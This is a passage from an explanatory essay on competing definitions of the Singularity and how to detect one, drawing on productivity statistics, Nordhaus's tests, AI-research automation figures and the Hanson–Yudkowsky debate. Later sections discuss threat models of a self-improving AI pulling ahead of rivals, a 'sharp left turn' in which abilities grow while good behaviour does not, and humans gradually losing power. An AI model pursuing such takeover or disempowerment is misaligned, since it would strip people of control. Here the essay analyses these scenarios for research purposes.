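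### An economy that needs no workers and grows no faster

Growth without workers could be slow if people consumed most of what the machines produced. Suppose machines worth 100 produce goods worth 10 a year, after the cost of replacing machines that wear out. Their owners consume 7 and use the other 3 to build more machines. The economy then grows by 3 percent a year with nobody working. This meets the definition of labour-free growth, but the economy grows no faster than the world economy does today.

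Going by Binder's figures, slow growth by choice seems unlikely to last if robots are cheap. If growth falls in proportion to reinvestment, people would have to consume about 96 percent of output to hold growth in his automated economy to 3 percent a year. He expects companies and countries to reinvest most of what they produce to keep up with rivals. Governments could limit the number of robots, but factories might move to a country that didn't. Keeping growth slow would probably require nearly every country to stick to an agreement for decades, even though any one of them could get richer by leaving it.

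A scarce input could slow growth even if nobody chose to slow it. Suppose each new robot in the robot and steel economy also needed a rare metal whose supply could grow by only 3 percent a year. Once the stockpile ran out, robot production could grow no faster than 3 percent a year unless the robots found a substitute, even though they needed no human help.

Finally, physical output might grow very fast while measured growth stayed low. Robot-made goods could become so cheap that people spend only 2 percent of their money on them and the other 98 percent on things that nobody can make more of, such as the use of land in the most popular places. If robot production then doubled in a year, GDP would grow by only about 2 percent, because statisticians weight each good by how much people spend on it. A definition based on GDP would therefore not register the jump in production.

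### When both definitions describe the same event

If production no longer needed workers, growth would jump under three assumptions. First, machines would have to copy themselves quickly, and their owners would have to allow it. Second, no essential input could stay scarce. Third, people would have to keep spending much of their income on what the machines made, or the jump would not appear in GDP.

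Even then, growth might jump years before the economy could do without workers. In Lee's example of 99 percent automation, output can grow 100-fold before workers run short. If the economy doubled every three months, as in the slower of Hanson's forecasts based on a 15-year doubling time, it would reach that limit in about 20 months. It would then have to automate the last 1 percent or slow down, and the Singularity's dates under the two definitions would be within a couple of years of each other. At 15 percent a year, the fastest growth in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, reaching the limit would take about 33 years. The Singularity could then come in the 2030s if defined by faster growth, but in the 2060s if defined by growth without human labour.

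## How would anyone know that the Singularity had begun?

The answer depends on what "the Singularity" means. If it means faster science, there is some evidence that it began in 2026. If it means a lasting jump in economic growth, it hasn't begun in the United States, where productivity is growing at close to its average rate since 1947. If it means that growth no longer needs human labour, nobody has run a test that could show whether it has begun.

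### Clark's announcement

In a lecture published in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here." He meant that AI had begun to speed up scientific and technical progress so much that people would struggle to keep up. He took the definition from Vinge's 1993 essay, which predicted that minds more intelligent than humans would speed up progress and create still more intelligent minds.

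Clark cited evidence from several fields. AI systems now write software better and more efficiently than the vast majority of engineers, and Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. In mathematics, AI supplied the central ideas for solutions to famous problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs designed largely by AI are in trials. AI systems can also suggest experiments and carry out some of them by operating laboratory equipment remotely.

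This is strong evidence that AI can contribute at the frontier of several sciences, but weaker evidence about the pace of science as a whole. Showing a speed-up would require comparing the rate of important discoveries, or the number of researchers needed for each one, with earlier years. As Clark noted, for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers while the average researcher has achieved less. If AI has reversed this trend, research productivity should start to rise across many fields. The amount of code a company writes is a poor substitute for these measures, because ten times as much code need not produce ten times as many useful results.

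Clark also claimed that the cause of the speed-up had arrived, but told the audience to expect most of its effect "in the coming years". In *Import AI 455*, published in May, Clark (2026) had given a more than 60 percent chance that AI systems would be able to build their own successors without human involvement by the end of 2028. So by his own account, the feedback loop that Good and Vinge described was probably not yet complete when he announced the Singularity.

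The lecture also included an economic forecast. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's internal models, American output rises from just over $30 trillion now to $44 trillion by 2030. Clark admitted that this "sounds very outlandish". *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that this is the most extreme of three scenarios. Output in 2030 would be $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion in the two milder ones, and $33.5 trillion with no extra boost from AI.

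Reaching $44 trillion would take growth of 9 or 10 percent a year for four years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but well below the 20 or 30 percent that most economic definitions require. The figures also appear to match the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, and in their extreme scenario people still do more than half of today's cognitive work. So the economy could grow as fast as Clark's boldest figure implies without meeting either economic definition of the Singularity.

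Many forecasters expect much less. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80 percent of each group it surveyed expected the world to still closely resemble today's at the end of 2030. That prediction allows for a good deal of scientific progress, so some respondents could agree with Clark about science and still expect ordinary life to change little.

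### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, works out what an approaching Singularity should look like in economic statistics. He dates the Singularity to when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. He also describes it as the point where superintelligent computers make people "economically superfluous", which is close to the labour-free growth definition. He tests for the faster growth and assumes that it would accompany the end of the need for human labour.

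Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, had not made that assumption. Nordhaus quotes him as writing in 1965 that computers would, within his own time, be able to do anything a person can do. Simon still expected productivity to keep rising at a rate "not greatly accelerated". Nordhaus thought that if the first prediction came true, the second would probably be wrong.

Nordhaus began with the cost of a standard computation, which fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. This decline did not necessarily raise overall growth, because people also need physical goods such as food, and production also takes labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other goods and inputs.

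Nordhaus looked first at what people buy. If they spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, the economy would shift towards its fastest-improving industries. American data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929 show a slight shift the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. People did spend a growing share on information technology, but he found no consistent sign that falling prices were the reason. This counts against the faster of the two futures that Quiggin described, in which cheap computing makes up a growing share of what people buy.

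Nordhaus thought only substitution in production could make growth rise without limit. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, machines improve by 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 1.25. Little seems to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth rises sharply, passing 20 percent a year around the time capital owners receive 80 percent of all income.

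The simulation suggests several signs that would appear before growth takes off. Nordhaus looked for them in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1, and the data can't show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
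| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | It had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| The stock of capital is growing ever faster than output | It had fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets make up a growing share of capital | Their share was rising, although the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive |
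| Productivity is accelerating in industries that use information technology, a sign of growth the statistics miss | It was not accelerating across these industries | Negative |

The last test addresses a common complaint that official statistics overlook the benefits of digital technology. If computers and software had improved more than the statistics recorded, the businesses that bought them should have been able to produce more than expected. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

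He then extended the two positive trends into the future. Capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information assets would take more than a century to become dominant enough. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near". The final version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), appeared in an American Economic Association journal before the boom in generative AI.

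### The same signs in 2026

Productivity growth has recovered since Nordhaus wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it rose 2.4 percent. It has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

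This is an improvement on a poor decade, but it only brings productivity growth back to about its post-1947 average of 2.2 percent. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pick-up mainly to causes older than generative AI. Output per hour in manufacturing fell by 0.1 percent over the year, whereas an industrial explosion should raise it enormously.

A single quarter is also a poor guide. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) carried the first estimate for the same three months, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised by 1.3 percentage points a month later. The bureau's figure for the whole year rose much less, from 2.1 percent in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

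The change in capital's share is more striking. Workers' pay accounted for 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.3 percent for everyone else. Nordhaus's trend line implies about 45 percent by now, so capital's share is slightly above his trend if the two measures are comparable. If it kept rising at his pace from 47.3 percent, it would reach 80 percent in about 2096.

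Extending a straight line is a weak way to date such an event, though. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income depends on the amount of effective machinery per worker, where a machine that is twice as productive counts as two. Raising capital's share of income from 40 to 80 percent means raising this ratio sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. That takes 7,776 times as much effective machinery per worker if the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, but only 36 times as much if it is 2.

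| Effective machinery per worker doubles every | Years to an 80 percent capital share, elasticity 1.25 | Years, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 129 | 52 |
| 2 years | 26 | 10 |
| 1 year | 13 | 5 |

The date is therefore highly sensitive to how easily machines can replace workers and how fast machinery multiplies. AI could change both, the first through better robots and the second through robots that build more robots. Nordhaus's trends describe an economy in which neither had happened, so they were reasonable evidence that no Singularity was under way in 2015, but much weaker evidence about 2040.

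His first test may also matter less than he thought. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which output can become infinite at a finite date even though machines and workers are hard to substitute for each other at any one moment. Economic activity generates data that make machines better at individual tasks. Neither more data nor more machinery could produce runaway growth alone, but each speeds up the accumulation of the other. In such an economy, an elasticity below 1 would reflect the present mix of tasks and be of very little use for predicting future growth.

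AI has shown up most clearly in investment. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. This fits Nordhaus's fifth test, since such spending adds to the stock of information assets. But building a data centre raises GDP whether or not anyone later puts it to good use, so an investment boom can come before a jump in growth or before a crash.

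### How long it would take to notice a jump

Growth varies from year to year even when nothing important has changed. Suppose it averages 2 percent over the long run, and a single year typically differs from that by about 2 percentage points. A four-year average would typically differ by only about 1 point, so it would take roughly four years to distinguish a rise to 4 percent from chance variation. A rise to 20 percent would stand out in the first year, although it would take longer to show that it was more than a temporary surge.

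How much warning people get also depends on how suddenly growth speeds up. Nordhaus expected signs to appear over decades, which would give people time to prepare. In the sudden transition that Hanson imagined, growth looks ordinary one year and reaches 50 percent three years later. Slow-moving statistics such as capital's share of income could give little warning of such a fast change.

*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, sets a practical standard. It fits a simple statistical model to quarterly American growth between late 2020 and 2025 and calculates the range in which 99 percent of future quarters should fall. A quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would be far outside that range, and would be good evidence of a new era unless the economy was recovering from a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis. A quarter at 5 percent would be within the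 range, so it would not show that a new era had begun.

By this standard, some forecasts are easier to check than others. Elon Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, a deadline that passes by the middle of 2027. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon guessed that American growth would exceed 5 percent in 2027, but growth just above 5 percent would still look like an ordinary good year.

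### Kurzweil's growth forecasts

Ray Kurzweil made one of the earliest forecasts of this kind. In a January 2001 version of his essay on accelerating returns, he wrote that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, which policymakers then treated as the limit, and that the underlying growth rate would keep rising. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short.

FAI compared this forecast with actual growth. Between 2002 and 2024, American growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years: 2004, early in the housing boom, and 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The worst recession since the 1930s came between them. Kurzweil dropped the key paragraph from later reprints of the essay, and FAI knows of no numerical growth forecast he has made since. Recent figures don't support the old forecast either, since American business output outside farming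 has grown by an average of 2.7 percent a year since late 2019.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil conceded that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called it a puzzle. He argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of information technology. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid $3.1 million for a computer in 1963, all of which counted towards GDP. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars, and much of what people do with it is free and so adds nothing to GDP.

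He tried to estimate the missing value from the time people spend. American adults who used social media spent about 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020. If each hour was worth at least the minimum wage to them, the total came to $287 billion that year. By similar reasoning, all social media together were worth more than $1 trillion a year to their users.

Even if that estimate is right, it explains little of the missing growth. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so an extra $1 trillion would have raised it by about 5 percent. Spread over the 15 years in which social media grew, this adds about a third of a percentage point to yearly growth, which would hardly have changed FAI's comparison. A simpler explanation, which FAI mentions, is that people may value each further improvement in computing less than the last.

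Kurzweil's failed forecast shows that decades of exponential progress in computing can leave the rate of economic growth unchanged. It doesn't refute his view of the Singularity, which he dates to 2045 and bases on technology. If GDP also fails to capture the benefits of AI, a Singularity in his sense could arrive without appearing in the growth figures that would reveal one in Hanson's sense.

### Does AI research still need people?

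The labour-free growth definition needs a different kind of evidence, and even productivity statistics would eventually become unusable. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft, where cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite or, strictly, undefined. Output per hour of work would likewise be undefined in an economy with no workers.

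AI research is a natural place to look first, because AI companies are eager to automate it and have begun to publish figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

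Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported the next month that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model had scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed that to more computing power and investment. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

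The two companies' figures are compatible. Suppose AI takes over 26 percent of the work in a laboratory and the researchers who did it move to the other 74 percent. If every kind of work is essential, the same staff can now do about 35 percent more research. That gain is useful but happens only once, and increasingly difficult problems could easily offset it, so a company could automate a quarter of its research and see little change in the trend.

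Neither figure measures what would happen if the people left, which is the test Cotra proposed. If AI led 26 of a laboratory's 100 projects, Anthropic's figure would be 26 percent however much those projects depended on people. If they needed people to choose the goals, notice mistakes and repair the computers, removing the staff would soon stop all 100. But if the supervisors only approved decisions the AI would have made anyway, the 26 projects would continue, and the AI might manage some of the other 74.

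DeepMind's figures are just as ambiguous. An AI that could do research alone, but only slowly, might not noticeably speed up a large human team. The share of code changes that involve people, 88 percent, also reflects how the company chooses to work. People may contribute because the AI would fail without them, or because the company wants a person to look at code before it is released.

Direct evidence that growth no longer needs human labour would require removing people from at least part of the work. A company could give AI agents a research problem and a fixed budget, allow no human contact for three months, and compare their progress with that of a team of people and AI agents. Even a good result would be evidence only about research.

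### How the question changes the forecast

Forecasts have a similar problem, because small changes in wording can move the expected date by decades. The clearest example is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). Some researchers answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered questions about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do the same for every occupation.

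| Year by which the combined forecast gives an even chance | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 | 2116 |

The gap in 2023 was 69 years, which is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is difficult to see which occupation they could not do. Respondents to both questions were also told to consider what would be feasible rather than what companies would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury.

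The answers most likely differ because the questions bring different examples to mind. Someone asked about tasks may think of tests and benchmarks on which AI improves every year, while someone asked about occupations may think of surgeons or electricians, whose jobs involve physical work, responsibility and unexpected problems. The researchers asked about occupations had also just considered when machines would take over several particular jobs, which may have made the obstacles more vivid.

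Both dates are forecasts of when machines will do everything better and more cheaply than people, not of when growth will stop needing labour. Growth without workers could come earlier, using machines that were worse or more expensive than people but could do all the essential jobs. It could also come later, if machines were capable of every job but nobody had built enough of them. Survey respondents might well give a third date if they were asked when output could keep rising without anyone working.

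### The latest readings

Each definition has its own indicator, and some of the indicators are much better than others.

| Definition | What to look for | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Faster science (Vinge's definition, as Clark uses it) | More discoveries per researcher across many fields | Major results in mathematics and biology in 2026, but these are examples and not a rate |
| Intelligence explosion | AI research that speeds up because AI does it | Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August 2026; Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up as of October |
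| Growth-era definition | A large, lasting jump in the growth rate | American productivity rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to its long-run average |
| Nordhaus's definition | Growth above 20 percent a year, with capital's share of income near 80 percent as a sign that it is close | Capital's share is about 47 percent |
| Scale definition | A change in human life as large as the one industry brought | No agreed measure; about 80 percent of each group in one 2026 survey expected 2030 to look much like 2026 |
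| Labour-free growth definition | Output that would keep rising if everyone stopped work | No direct test; the American labour share is at a record low of 52.7 percent, but this shows only who gets the income |

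## What does each definition tell researchers to study?

Researchers who define the Singularity as a jump in growth have reason to study earlier jumps and how an economy would work after the next one. Those who use the scale definition have reason to study how institutions, wages and governments changed in past upheavals. Those who define it as labour-free growth have reason to ask which work machines can do, how fast factories can make those machines, who owns them, and what would protect people if nobody needed their work. Researchers have started on all of these topics. Others study the intelligence explosion and look for different evidence.

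### Describing the next era in advance

Vinge's original definition of the Singularity left researchers little to study, because it treated the future after the event as unknowable. Bostrom wanted to drop unpredictability from the definition, and objected in 1998 that assuming it creates a "mental block". He argued that whoever builds a superintelligence will probably try to give it goals they already hold, so researchers can list the likely goals and work out what kind of world each would produce. This approach works only if the builders succeed in giving it those goals, and Bostrom accepted that they might make a serious mistake. Hanson made the same complaint and asked Vinge to stop calling the future unknowable.

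In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) then described one possible era in detail. He assumes that engineers can cheaply emulate human brains, and calls the emulations "ems". He works out the rest by applying standard findings from physics, economics and the other social sciences. Where a detail is uncertain, he chooses the most likely value or the one simplest to analyse.

For example, Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed can meet comfortably only within 15 kilometres of each other. A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react, so these ems react in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels about 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a signal to go 15 kilometres and back. Fast ems who work together therefore need to be in the same city, and Hanson expects most ems to live in a few very dense cities.

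He estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks, based partly on the trend across past eras and partly on how long factories today take to produce their own mass in goods. The factory evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on ancient population figures. If the em era involved about as much growth as earlier eras, it would last only a year or two.

Wages in this world would be low because anyone could copy a good worker. Once ems copied from a thousand different people compete for jobs, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of running an em. Yet wages would make up a larger share of world income than they do now, since ems would do nearly all the work. If ems were counted as workers, the measured labour share would rise while biological humans lost almost all their jobs.

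*The Age of Em* says little about biological humans, who live comfortably on the margins of em society. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan praises Hanson but complains that the analysis tacitly treats ems as "just as human as you or me". If Hanson were neutral, Caplan argues, about half of the book would be about biological humans. A researcher who starts from the growth-era definition can easily leave these humans out, because people who contribute little to growth have little effect on the forecast.

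Hanson defended the narrow focus in an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. He said that if the future deserves a hundred books of scenarios, any scenario with at least a 1 percent chance deserves one. That justifies writing the book, but much of its detail depends on ems arriving before other kinds of AI. Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems appeared. This now looks wrong, because nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems that don't copy one already write software and solve famous mathematical problems. His argument about factories that can make workers still applies to such systems, but his predictions about ems' personalities and marriages probably don't.

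### Learning from past upheavals

Anton Korinek, whose work uses the scale definition, starts with earlier technological revolutions. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an account of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, pays particular attention to the shift from a Malthusian economy to an industrial one. But growth is only one of the nine "Grand Challenges" that *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets for economists. The others are innovation, who receives the income, who makes the decisions, rivalry between countries, the spread of information, the dangers of AI, people's well-being and the transition. The list is long because a change as large as industrialisation could appear in any of these areas.

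History also suggests that people's reactions to a technology can matter as much as what it does. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) gives the example of a bank run, in which a healthy bank fails because enough customers believe it will. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. Workers who thought AI was about to replace them might strike or vote for a ban years before any machine could do their jobs. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and early choices to become hard to reverse. He gives no probabilities, so his account is more useful as a list of things to study than as a forecast.

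This programme also includes research on governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that competition between states strongly affects how well states treat people. A technology that seems beneficial can leave people worse off if it gives an advantage to more unequal forms of government. Two countries could therefore get the same machines and the same growth, with very different results for their citizens.

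For a long time, few economists worked on any of this. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) quotes two complaints about the neglect. In 2020 Trammell and Korinek wrote that economists had mainly studied AI's effects on jobs and had paid "little direct attention" to a possible Singularity in growth or to the risk that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Nordhaus found "much about robots but remarkably little writing on Singularity" in modern macroeconomics. Although he still considered the Singularity science fiction, Naudé set out to fill the gap and suggested, among other things, models in which AI makes growth collapse.

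In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek wrote that economists had "begun to engage earnestly" with the theory, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published their survey in 2026. NBER held its *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025) at Stanford in September 2025, and it also has a book of sixteen studies on subjects from market structure to human purpose. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, urged economists to study the risk of human extinction.

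This change is real, but a few people organised much of it. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal wrote the research agenda, ran the workshop and edited the book. According to Forbes (2026), they also helped organise July's "We Must Act Now" statement. They chose the term "transformative AI", so most of the new work uses the vocabulary of the scale definition.

Past upheavals could mislead researchers because they all happened in societies that needed workers. British wages lagged behind output for part of the industrial revolution and later caught up, but employers in 1850 had to hire people to run their machines. If employers no longer had to, that recovery would be poor evidence that wages would recover again.

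### When nobody needs people's work

If the Singularity means growth that no longer needs human labour, much of the research it calls for is technical, such as measuring how easily machines can replace workers and finding out whether robots could build chips and power stations. Researchers would also need to study what would happen to people's incomes, which is harder to predict than it seems.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019. It estimates that further automation would raise average wages even though the labour share would fall again. To see how this can happen, suppose there are ten machines for every worker, each machine is as good as a person at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1.

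| Share of tasks that machines do | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.92 | 60% | 2.95 |
| 55% | 7.06 | 45% | 3.18 |
| 80% | 10.41 | 20% | 2.08 |

At first, workers gain because output grows faster than their share of it shrinks. Later, their share shrinks faster than output grows, and wages fall. The turning point depends on how many machines there are per worker, so researchers can't tell from a falling labour share alone whether workers are getting poorer.

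Some jobs might also survive full automation because customers want a person to do them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and overseeing AI as possibilities. Such jobs could pay well, but a strike by singers couldn't cut off the electricity supply. People might therefore keep their incomes and still lose the power that comes from being needed.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues examine this loss of power. They argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, economies and governments need people's work to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. This need for people's work protects them, but it is easy to overlook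 because no society has ever been without it.

Their closest real example is the "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or another resource instead of from taxing its citizens. Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, 80 of it from workers. If it neglects schools and wages fall by a quarter, it loses 20. If AI companies pay 80 and workers pay only 20, it loses 5 from the same neglect, so it has much less financial reason to care about schools.

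The comparison with oil is suggestive but far from conclusive. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a healthy democracy, probably in part because it was a democracy before it found oil. But Norway still needs its people to work, and a fully automated state would not.

One possible remedy is to tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues favour progressive taxes on income from AI, but warn that redistribution makes people more dependent on the government just as the government becomes less dependent on them. Another is to give people shares in the machines. But in Edhan and Hellman's model, investors who expect workers' incomes to shrink can start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, so workers could lose influence over investment early. The power that comes with ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge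 (2025), who points out that English landowners were rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and its share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and ordinary capital. These measures could reveal a loss of human influence years before growth stopped needing people. A researcher who watched only for that threshold would miss the earlier loss, because workers can lose most of their bargaining power while employers still need a few of them.

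Jedlička objects that people in such scenarios do not resist as catastrophe approaches. He says the scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that would slow them down, such as mass protest. This is a good criticism of any claim that disempowerment will be smooth. But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why resistance might fail, which is that a government with AI surveillance and automated security forces could stop a protest before it grew. Resistance would therefore be most likely to work early, when a general strike could still shut down the economy.

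### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

People who study the intelligence explosion are less concerned with the economy as a whole. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) separates Good's idea from a general economic speed-up, which Yudkowsky notes people often call a Singularity. In Hanson's model of machine labour, for instance, the economy doubles within months without any mind smarter than a human. Yudkowsky wanted to know what would happen if smarter minds did the inventing.

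Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to improve one another and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

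Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. The team had an excellent idea and a long head start, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He couldn't recall any small team that had suddenly gained power as the hypothetical UberTool would.

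Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. He thought an AI that redesigned itself would be more like the first human brains, and said that even farming "sets too low a standard". Hanson had listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead, including how easily information leaks to rivals and whether success depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky added how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into improving the competitor itself. Researchers can study most of these factors in existing industries, so the list is more useful than the argument over Engelbart.

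In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the same multiplication had involved only the neutrons that came out at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on how long each round of improvement took as well as how much it gained. An AI that rewrote its own software could finish many rounds before one that needed new chip factories finished its first.

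Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle**: improvements get so hard that the feedback dies out. If 1,000 units of work produce 3 units of improvement, and each further unit takes ten times as much work, reinvesting those 3 units adds only about 0.001.
- **Combustion**: AI gradually takes over more of the world's research, and growth rises smoothly to a much higher rate. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly Hanson's view.
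- **Explosion**: one AI improves itself quickly using software and computers it can get at once, and pulls far ahead of everyone else.

He cited human evolution as evidence for an explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become drastically harder to produce. He also argued that economic history can't settle the question, because farmers and factory owners reinvested their gains in land and machines but never in faster or larger brains. This is a serious objection to using past growth eras to forecast a world with self-improving AI, although evolution is also an uncertain guide to engineering.

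Yudkowsky asked each side to write down how much improvement it expected from each investment in intelligence, and to say which historical observations would prove it wrong. For this test, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have to show both the share of its research that AI does and how much better each AI system became at designing the next.

Researchers who looked only for an intelligence explosion could miss two of the largest changes described above. Hanson's em economy could double every few weeks without superhuman minds, and people could gradually lose influence without any single leap in AI's abilities.

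### Why the word went out of use and came back

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, largely stopped talking about the Singularity. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, explains that people had used the word inconsistently. Yudkowsky's organisation changed its name from the Singularity Institute to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

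Narrower terms let researchers say exactly where they disagree. A "hard takeoff", also called "FOOM", is a sudden transition to superintelligence, and a "soft takeoff" is a gradual one. Paul Christiano, for example, predicts a slow takeoff but also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, which is hard to express if "the Singularity" covers both. The AI researcher Nate Soares uses "sharp left turn" to describe an AI's abilities suddenly extending to many new areas while its good behaviour doesn't. This could happen even if the AI had never improved itself.

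The word came back in 2026 mainly through industry leaders such as Hassabis and Clark, who were speaking to developers, bankers and officials. These audiences are more likely to have heard of the Singularity than of a hard takeoff. AI had also begun to do a noticeable share of AI research, so the feedback loop that Good described seemed less hypothetical. Researchers have returned to the word more cautiously. Jedlička, for instance, uses it to separate a threshold in technology from a break in society, and he expects that the break in society could come first.
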